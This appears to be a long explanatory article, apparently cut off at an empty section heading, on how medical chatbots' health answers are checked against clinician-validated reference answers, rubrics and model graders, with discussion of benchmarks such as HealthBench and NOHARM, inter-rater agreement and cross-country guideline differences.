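# Checking Medical Chatbots Against Clinician-Validated Answers in Several Languages

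## What does it mean to check a chatbot's health answer?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. People ask them about symptoms, test results and medicines in many languages. Checking an answer means comparing it with a standard, such as a treatment guideline or a doctor's opinion. The choice of standard matters because the correct answer can depend on the country, the date and the doctor.

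The number of people asking ChatGPT about health has grown quickly. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put it in January at one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or over 200 million people a week. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives 230 million for June, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives more than 300 million for July. These are the company's own counts, and they are broad, with examples that include building a healthier routine as well as understanding a lab result.

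Surveys provide firmer evidence for the United States. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June for the Pew Research Center and reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Asian Americans were the most likely of any racial or ethnic group to do so, at 56%, but that estimate covers only English speakers. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reported a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, in which 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. KFF also found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those under 30, had asked AI about their mental health in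 the past year.

Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of AI advice, although only a third of users trusted the information. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, a third of American adults saw no advantage in using AI for health questions.

### How often are the answers wrong?

In February 2025 a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The team sorted the 250 answers using criteria set in advance. It classed an answer as "problematic" if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic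 and 20% highly so. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and refused to answer only twice.

That result deserves less weight for two reasons. The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have inflated the error rate. The chatbots are also nearly two years old.

A test with plainer questions had very different results. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. Experts had already settled the right answers. In May 2025 the chatbots answered about 95% of the questions correctly in English and 94% in Chinese.

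One test found a failure rate of 50% and the other about 5%, though they were three months apart and covered several of the same companies' chatbots. Part of the gap comes from the hostile questions and part from the question format. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers in the first test, and Wu and colleagues asked no open-ended questions. The rest comes from what each team counted as an error. A chatbot can give the right yes or no about cranberries and still surround it with bad advice, which a yes-or-no score will miss. Wu and colleagues also marked "I do not know" as incorrect, and accuracy fell to about 92% in Chinese and 91% in English when they used a prompt that invited that answer.

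Results fell in between when the questions came from real patients. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* describes an experiment by Draelos and colleagues in which the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 13%. Newer chatbots seem to do better, though the evidence is thin. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which covers a single wrist injury, 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. None of those eight came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none of the 44 was potentially harmful.

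### Four ways to fail one question

Consider a question that someone in any country might type: "I have mild depression. Should I take an antidepressant?"

A chatbot's answer could be false. For example, it might say that antidepressants will lift a person's mood within a day or two, when they usually take some weeks to work. This is the easiest failure to catch, because anyone with a textbook can check the claim.

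It could also leave out something the person needs to know, such as that a talking therapy is an alternative or that stopping the tablets suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. The person might then decide badly even though every sentence in the answer is true. Omissions seem to be more common than false statements. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, earned only 38.2% of the points available under criteria set by physicians. Missing content accounted for 89% of the points lost on accuracy, and stated errors for 11%. Checking the citations would not have exposed the problem, because an Overview's score had no relationship to how well the cited pages supported it. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, no answer contradicted the guidelines or gave harmful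 advice, but Kimi and Gemini more often left out key information.

Advice can also be right in one country and wrong in another. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against routinely offering an antidepressant first for less severe depression unless the person prefers one, whereas the American Psychiatric Association's 2010 guideline recommends one as an initial choice for mild to moderate depression. An answer that follows the American guideline would mislead a reader in England, as would the phone number of an American crisis line. OpenAI says its physician reviewers look for answers that don't fit the local healthcare context, among other faults.

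Finally, advice that is sound for most people may be unsafe for the person asking. Someone who has had episodes of mania may have bipolar disorder, and an antidepressant taken alone can set off another episode. The question does not mention mania, so a good answer has to ask about it or give a warning. People often do not know what a chatbot needs to be told. *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* describes an experiment with older models, which identified the medical condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full written case, but in under 34.5% when members of the public described the same conditions in their own words.

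A chatbot can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* scored five chatbots' answers about diabetic nerve pain separately for accuracy, agreement with guidelines and safety. The chatbots differed in accuracy and even more in agreement with guidelines. The study detected no difference in safety, and all five gave some unsafe or potentially unsafe advice.

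### What testers compare the answer with

Ground truth is the set of answers or judgments that a test treats as correct. Somebody chooses those answers, so they are less certain than the word "truth" suggests. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, relied on regulators instead of doctors. They used 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British and EU authorities allow food companies to make, translated them, and asked seven models whether the evidence supported each one. Accuracy was high in English and lower in some other languages. But the list contained only authorised claims, so a model that answered "supported" every time would have scored 100%. The standard for a correct answer was also a legal one, specific to Britain and the EU.

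A reference answer is the answer that testers compare with a chatbot's answer to the same question. For a question about cranberries, it can be a single word. Qualified health professionals write or check clinician-validated reference answers under a stated procedure. The procedure matters because one doctor's unaided answer is an unreliable standard. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers of its GPT-5.5 Instant model higher. That result still depended on the reviewers' clinical judgment.

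The depression question has no one-word answer. For questions like this, testers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, written for one question, that a good answer should meet or avoid. Here is a small example with made-up weights.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a talking therapy as a first option | +5 | Yes |
| Asks or warns about past episodes of mania | +5 | No |
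| Explains that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms | +3 | Yes |
| Suggests taking a friend's leftover tablets | −8 | No |

The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, here 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. This answer earns 8 of 13, or 62%. If it had also suggested the leftover tablets, the total would have dropped to zero. Rubrics can therefore capture omissions and dangers that a yes-or-no key cannot, but each line and weight is a medical decision. The rubric's first line is uncontroversial in England. Under the 2010 American guideline, offering an antidepressant first would also be acceptable, so an answer that did so would unfairly lose points.

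Someone must then decide whether each answer meets each criterion. Two clinicians on Wu and colleagues' team marked 6,600 responses by hand. Many testers now use a model grader, a language model that judges another model's answers. It is much faster but still needs a standard to judge by.

### How guidelines grade their advice

Clinicians who write reference answers usually begin with a clinical practice guideline, a published set of treatment recommendations from a health authority or professional society. Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

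The panel begins by rating its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. The panel lowers the rating if the trials were badly run, if their results conflict or are imprecise, if their patients differ from those the guideline is for, or if unfavourable trials seem to have gone unpublished. Evidence from observational studies, which only record what happened to patients, starts at low, but the panel can raise the rating if the effect is very large.

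The panel then decides how strongly to recommend the treatment. A strong recommendation means the panel expects nearly all well-informed patients to want the treatment. A conditional one means it expects that many would want it and a fair number would not. The strength depends on the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value and often cost. Two panels can therefore read the same trials and recommend different things without either having made a mistake. Some bodies use their own wording. NICE, for example, writes "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weaker one.

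Conditional recommendations make it harder to build a test. If a guideline makes a conditional recommendation about antidepressants and the answer key records it as "yes", a chatbot that correctly says the answer depends on the person's preferences may lose the mark.

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is how well a chatbot's answer agrees with a correct answer. Cross-lingual consistency is how well the chatbot's answers to the same question in different languages agree with each other. The two are easy to confuse, and consistency is tempting to measure because it requires no answer key or doctors.

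Consistency across languages doesn't show that a chatbot's answers are correct. If it answers the depression question in English, Spanish and Hindi by saying that everyone with mild depression should start an antidepressant at once, all three answers are wrong. Correct answers can also differ, because guidance varies from place to place. A chatbot might tell a user in Leeds to try guided self-help first, and tell a Spanish-speaking user in Texas that medication and therapy are both reasonable starting points, and both answers would fit the local guidance.

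Nobody can work out a chatbot's consistency across languages from its accuracy scores either. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the chatbots got 78 of 1,650 answers wrong in English and 102 of 1,650 wrong in Chinese. If every error was a wrong "yes" or "no", these scores are compatible with answers that matched across the two languages anywhere from 89.1% to 98.5% of the time. The lower figure applies if no errors overlapped, and the higher one if every English error was on a question that the same chatbot also got wrong in Chinese.

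### The claim at issue

The strongest version of the argument for local validation is that an accuracy score has no clear meaning unless clinicians have checked the reference answers for the place where the user lives.

An accuracy score is the share of a chatbot's answers that match the reference answers. Some medical questions, such as how a drug works, are universal: the correct answer is the same everywhere. Others are country-dependent because the correct answer depends on local guidelines, licensing or services. Suppose a test has 80 universal questions and 20 country-dependent ones, and a chatbot answers all 100 exactly as American guidelines advise. American clinicians would score it at 100%, but if English guidance differs on 15 of the country-dependent questions, English clinicians would score the same answers at 85%. Calling the chatbot "accurate" doesn't specify which score is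 meant, and only the 85% score is useful to a user in Leeds.

Checking a chatbot's health answer requires clinicians as well as local documents, because a guideline addresses patients in general and may be out of date. Clinicians have to decide what a reply to one anxious person must include, which omissions are dangerous, and whether the published advice still holds.

The claim is weakest for questions that have the same answer everywhere. If all 100 questions were like the one about cranberries, the American and English scores would be identical, and one well-made answer key would work for everybody. The strength of the claim therefore depends largely on how many of the questions people actually ask resemble the one about mild depression rather than the one about cranberries.

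## How do clinicians produce reference answers, and how far do they agree?

Teams that build reference answers tend to follow the same five steps. They choose the questions, ask clinicians to write answers or scoring criteria, have other clinicians review the work independently, settle the disagreements and release the result. Each step involves choices that affect a chatbot's score, so two teams can both call their answers clinician-validated and still measure different things.

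### From a question to a released answer key

*MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written by practising clinicians. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 questions drawn at random from those that real patients had typed into K Health, a medical app. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) began with 4,356 written questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists. Three physicians picked 149 candidates and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and in 61% of them they adjusted the recommendations or added missing information. The final test, called NOHARM, includes only cases that every reviewing specialist approved, 100 in all, with ten from each of ten specialties.

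Selection can also make a test harder than everyday use. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, built a Chinese test of 2,500 cases at the technology company Alibaba. They excluded cases on which existing models had met more than half of the criteria. The 11 models they then tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. The scores are low partly because they removed the easier cases, so they don't mean that chatbots get half of ordinary Chinese health questions wrong.

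Next, clinicians write the reference answer, which for the question about mild depression could be a model paragraph or a list of things a good answer should contain. The 141 physicians behind ClinConsensus wrote lists, drawing on guidelines and local practice. In a pilot, short lists missed important content and long ones gave too much weight to minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team settled on 30 for every case.

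Other clinicians then review the work, ideally without seeing anyone else's verdict. If three doctors each independently reach the right verdict 85% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 94% of the time. The gain disappears if the doctors defer to each other, or if they all make the same mistake because they learned from the same outdated guideline. For NOHARM, three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every item without seeing each other's ratings. For ClinConsensus, a physician other than the author reviewed every case, and senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of the remaining cases.

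Adjudication turns conflicting verdicts into one. Reviewers may talk until they agree, a senior colleague may decide, or the team may apply a rule set in advance. The NOHARM team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a level. Some disagreements can't be resolved. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. In the American part of the data, they agreed at once on 67% of the answers and settled another 22% by adjudication. The researchers dropped the remaining 11%. Dropping disputed questions gives a cleaner answer key, but it also removes some of the hardest questions from the test.

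The last step is to release the answers and the individual verdicts so that outsiders can look for mistakes, but Bologna and colleagues found that only one of 14 earlier studies with expert ratings had done so. Once the answers are public, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not. The NOHARM team released 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. To see how such training would affect scores, the team trained a small model on the public cases. It scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main comparison showed that pattern.

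### Three designs

Clinicians' judgments usually end up in one of three forms.

| Design | What clinicians do | Can testers reuse it for a new chatbot? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reference answer | Write one good answer to each question | Yes, but someone must judge whether the new answer matches | A different good answer can look wrong |
| Expert ratings | Read and score each chatbot's answers | No, new answers need new ratings | Length and style can sway the raters |
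| Weighted rubric | List what an answer should and shouldn't contain, with points | Yes, but someone must check each criterion | The list and the points fix one view of what matters |

In MedExpert, five models answered 108 questions about young adult mental health and prenatal care, and specialist clinicians marked the factual errors and omissions in each of the 540 answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinicians also graded the harm from each omission as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. The paper defines an answer as incomplete if its worst omission was at least moderate, and by that definition 34% of the answers were incomplete. The grading matters because a plain count of omissions would treat a missing tip about sleep like a missing warning about suicide. The models included Llama 2, which is now very old, so the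 34% is weak evidence about current chatbots.

In CQA-Eval, physicians judged some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, and the ranking differed between the two methods. Each of the 100 patient questions had three answers, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians took part, and three of them rated each of the 300 question-answer pairs.

On whole answers, the physicians scored 0.78 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4 scored 0.92 and Llama 0.93. On individual sentences, the physicians scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.98 and Llama 0.93. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. The same effect could inflate chatbots' scores in any study that compares whole answers from doctors with longer ones from a model.

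A reference answer can also conflict with a rubric. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the ClinConsensus cases, and a separate group of physicians scored the answers against the rubrics. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The physicians probably left out things they should have mentioned, and the rubrics probably included more than a busy doctor would think necessary. So if a chatbot meets half the criteria in a rubric, its answer is not necessarily half wrong.

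### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

The best-known rubric test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the test's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Researchers have since reported faults in some of the criteria and in a Japanese version.

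The conversations are in more than one language, but the published data do not label the language of each one. DeLucia and colleagues had to pick out the English ones themselves. Anyone who wants a separate score for Spanish or Hindi would first have to sort the conversations by language.

One HealthBench user asks which medicines for postpartum depression they can buy. The answer recommends talking to a GP, midwife or health visitor (a nurse or midwife who visits families with young children in Britain). That is sensible advice in Britain, but a new mother in Texas has no health visitor to call. Physicians from many countries contributed to HealthBench, but if a user doesn't mention a country, whoever writes the criteria has to assume one or allow for several.

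Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model grader decides which criteria the answer meets. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the score for one conversation is the points earned, after any penalties, divided by the total of the positive points, as in the earlier depression rubric.

The test's overall score is the average score across conversations. If that average falls below 0, it becomes 0. It can't exceed 1, because no answer can earn more than the positive points available.

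Here is an example with three made-up conversations. In the third, the chatbot earns 3 points for good advice but loses 8 for suggesting taking a friend's leftover tablets.

| Conversation | Points earned | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 − 8 = −5 | 10 | −0.50 |

The overall score is (0.80 + 0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.30. Raising the third score to 0 before averaging would give 0.47, and dividing all the points earned by all the points available would give 15 ÷ 40, or 0.38. HealthBench's method gives every conversation equal weight, however many criteria it has, and a dangerous answer's negative score offsets part of a good answer's score.

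An average can still hide a dangerous answer, since a chatbot that scored 0.30 on all three conversations would get the same result as this one without recommending leftover tablets. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that they were particularly weak in emergencies and at asking users for missing information.

### Measuring harm

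NOHARM measures the potential for harm directly. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9, which produced 12,747 ratings. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, and 3 or less means a doctor should not. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. Physicians could also mark two actions as equivalent, so that a model isn't penalized for choosing one suitable antibiotic over another.

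In the latest version, the team tested 20 recent language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than no advice.

The team scored only written advice on selected cases, so these figures are not rates of harm to patients. The unanimity rule lowers them, because an error counts as severe only if all three physicians call it severe. The automatic grader raises them, because it often marks an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. The raters also worked mainly at academic medical centres, and the cases are questions from one doctor to another, which are very different from the message a patient asking about mild depression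 would write.

The NOHARM physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings counted as concordant if they fell within a three-point range, so concordant physicians could still disagree about how serious an error was. For example, three physicians who rated an action 7, 8 and 9 would all recommend it, but one would consider leaving it out a mild error and another a severe one.

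### What kappa measures

Raw agreement can mislead because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Imagine that two doctors each judge the same 100 chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. They agree on 80, and each marks 70 as correct. If they had judged at random while keeping to those proportions, both would say "correct" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and both would say "incorrect" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 58% agreement. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

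kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. These doctors got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa can mislead too, particularly when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. If two doctors each reject two answers out of 100 but reject different ones, they agree on 96 answers, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of raters gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, but the kappa was −0.01. A careful study therefore reports percentage agreement, kappa and how often each verdict occurred.

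### How far doctors agree

Physicians usually agree well beyond chance, but far from perfectly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models had answered German clinical questions correctly. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model, with an average kappa of 0.61. Judging safety may be harder. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 on a sample of 50 answers. This kappa was low partly because one verdict was much more common than the other.

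HealthBench provides the largest sample. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.36.

CQA-Eval shows how much doctors' agreement depends on what they are judging. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that someone guessing would choose each option equally often. In the earlier example of 80 agreements out of 100, it would give 0.60 instead of 0.52, so the CQA-Eval figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above. The two sentence-level figures come from scoring the sentence ratings in different ways.

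| What the physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Does it address the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it explain the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Physicians mostly agree when they check statements against medical knowledge one sentence at a time. Judging whether an answer has explained the risks requires deciding what it should have included, and physicians agreed much less on this under either method. This is a problem for testers because doctors' judgments are least reliable on omissions, which are a common and often serious failure in chatbots' health answers.

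### What most studies do

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and found gaps in the reliability of human evaluation and in how widely its results apply. They proposed a standard workflow that includes adjudication.

A more recent review suggests that practice remains uneven. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) examined 71 studies published up to July 2025. Clinicians from a single specialty did all the judging in 51 of them, and at least 22 studies had only one or two judges. Researchers commonly used five-point scales and rubrics they had devised themselves, and only two studies used a validated instrument. Five studies didn't define what they were measuring.

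The review also found that in most of the 71 studies, researchers used "accuracy" to mean factual correctness. Only 12 studies checked agreement with guidelines or similar standards, and only four checked whether the information was up to date. A chatbot could have done well in most of these studies while giving advice that didn't match current guidance where its user lived.

Studies also often leave out agreement figures. Only four of the 14 earlier studies that Bologna and colleagues examined reported how far their experts agreed. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a five-point gap between two chatbots reflects a real difference in quality or disagreement among the judges.

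### If doctors disagree, is there anything to validate?

In field trials for the current American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, agreement between clinicians on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28. This seems to support the sceptical view that if doctors can't agree on the right answer, there isn't one, and a clinician-validated answer key is just somebody's opinion.

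But diagnosing a patient is different from checking an answer. Two psychiatrists can disagree about whether someone has major depression and still agree that antidepressants usually take weeks to work and that stopping them suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Much of what chatbots tell people about depression is general information like this.

Disagreements can also be less serious than they look. In the larger, German part of the myeloma data, experts initially agreed on only 65% of 500 answers. Of the adjudicated disagreements, 39% were equivalent answers in different words, 36% made no clinical difference, and only 8% were clinically significant, which is at most about 3% of all the answers. These questions were about what a patient's records showed, and experts would probably disagree more seriously about advice. Even so, a kappa calculated before adjudication can exaggerate how much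 doctors differ about medicine.

Some disagreement comes from badly specified questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds that physicians would disagree more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but didn't rise when the medicine was uncertain. A test's builders could add the missing details, such as the user's country or whether they have ever had a manic episode. But this would remove only a small part of the disagreement, because missing information explained about 3% of its variation. Replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians wouldn't help much either. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the disagreement was specific to the individual case, and nothing they measured predicted it well.

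Where competent doctors disagree, an answer key can accept more than one answer, as NOHARM does with equivalent treatments, or record how their opinions divide. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes MENTAT, a set of questions about American psychiatric practice that keeps differing expert opinions instead of forcing a single answer. If seven of ten psychiatrists would offer therapy first and three would offer medication first, a tester could give either answer partial credit, or check whether the chatbot tells the user that doctors differ.

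The sceptic is right about some questions, but testers can measure how much clinicians disagree. That disagreement also limits how precise a chatbot's score can be. If two good doctors agree 80% of the time, a chatbot that agrees with one of them 80% of the time is doing as well as the other doctor. A chatbot that agreed with that doctor 95% of the time might only have learned the doctor's habits.

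Doctors who share a guideline can agree with each other and still be wrong for a patient elsewhere. In the earlier example, English and American guidance differed on 15 of 100 questions. Each country's doctors could agree among themselves on all 100, and the difference would not show up in either panel's kappa. Finding those 15 questions requires clinicians from both countries.

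## Can health answers be checked without clinicians?

A physician who spent one minute on each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would need about 800 hours to grade a single chatbot, and its developer might release a new version before the physician finished. Instead of relying on physicians, testers therefore have another language model do the grading, count how often answers from different models or in different languages agree, or check the answers against published sources. Some researchers use no answer key at all.

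### Grading with a clinician's criteria

People use the term "model grader" for two jobs. In the first, a clinician has already written a reference answer or a rubric, and the model checks the chatbot's answer against it. For the question about mild depression, it might check whether the answer offers a talking therapy, which mostly takes careful reading. In the second, the model is given only the question and the answer, and judges whether the answer is true, complete and safe. That takes the same medical judgment that the test is supposed to measure in the chatbot.

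Model graders do well on average when they work from a clinician's criteria. OpenAI compared its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians using macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. It scores the grader separately on criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met, then averages the two scores. This keeps a grader from scoring well by always answering "met", which would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but earn a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, and agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes the same check on Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

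The check covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, while nearly all of HealthBench's criteria each apply to only one conversation. It also pools the languages, so it doesn't show how well the graders do in Hindi. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) collected new physician verdicts to validate its grader in Japanese.

Results from other languages are fairly reassuring. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* describes a test in which ten physicians and nine models graded the same answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, compared with 0.709 for individual physicians against their colleagues' verdict. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the kappa between a DeepSeek grader and medical experts was 0.649. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient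 Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models came closer to the original expert panels than a second group of human scorers did, although that group rescored only 30 cases.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that model graders often had moderate to strong agreement with experts, though this varied widely between tasks. Agreement also varied within a single task in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to users who show signs of psychosis. A jury of three models had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa ranged from 0.34 for judging whether a reply "embellishes" to 0.97 for detecting that it contained no referral. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury's scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of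 the time, with the lowest figure for clinical safety. Counting scores one point apart as agreement is a lenient test.

A model judge can do well on average but fail on the criterion that matters most. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges in which the best one reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

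### How much one reference answer helps

In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and the University of Washington collected 16,041 expert ratings of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade answers using between zero and three reference answers written by medical professionals. The table shows how closely the models' grades tracked doctors' ratings of English answers about skin problems and wounds. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

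| Grader and topic | No reference answer | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

On the skin questions, adding a single reference answer more than doubled the correlation. Even the best figures are modest, but both models are old, and current graders would probably do better in every column. The gap between the first two columns is therefore more useful than the figures themselves.

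Yim and colleagues also tested older automatic metrics, which compare texts by formula. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was almost useless in English, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.13. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, did better, and on two of the three Chinese sets it matched or beat the model graders. The researchers suggest that the short Chinese answers made this easier. The Chinese finding is tentative because a single rater scored all the answers, but it suggests that a metric chosen for English may not work as well in another language.

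Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, tested whether automatic metrics could rank whole systems. They collected answers from 28 AI systems for 100 cases in which patients or relatives had asked about a hospital stay, and had three experts rate each of the 2,800 answers. They then compared the experts' ranking of the systems with the metrics' rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of systems in the same order.

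When BERTScore compared the systems' answers with clinicians' answers, its ranking of the systems had a tau as high as 0.56 with the experts' ranking on whether the answers addressed the question. The two rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs of systems. When metrics compared the answers with sentences from the hospital notes instead, some disagreed with the experts more often than they agreed. BLEU, a word-overlap metric, had a tau of −0.39, so its ranking matched the experts' on only about 30% of pairs. Testers could therefore get a useful ranking from 100 clinician-written answers, without paying experts to rate 2,800. Soni and Demner-Fushman found the metrics less reliable for single answers, so a metric that ranks systems well could still miss a harmful answer.

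### Judging without help

Judging completeness is much harder for models without a list of what each answer should contain. DeLucia and colleagues asked three models to decide, using only general scales, whether health answers left out anything important. The models' AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. Random guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of the set.

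When the models and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For one pregnancy question, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's was a missing mention of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. When the models were given the clinicians' criteria, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues set that result aside as circular because another model had used the same criteria to produce the scores that stood in for the clinicians' verdicts.

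Results for mental health chatbots were similar. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, found that leading language models were right only 52% of the time when used as judges. The researchers did better by having a model rate narrower features, such as how much hedging an answer contained and whether the names in it were plausible, and training a statistical program on human verdicts to combine the ratings. Its F1 for false statements was 0.717 on the team's own data, and 0.637 for omissions. The method still needed thousands of answers labelled by people.

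Individual annotators did not do well either, with an average F1 of 0.536. The nine licensed mental health providers averaged 0.426, below the 0.667 for members of the public. The groups were small, and false statements and omissions were so rare that some annotators saw none. Still, the result is a reason to have several clinicians check answers independently and to adjudicate their disagreements.

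### Leniency and favouritism

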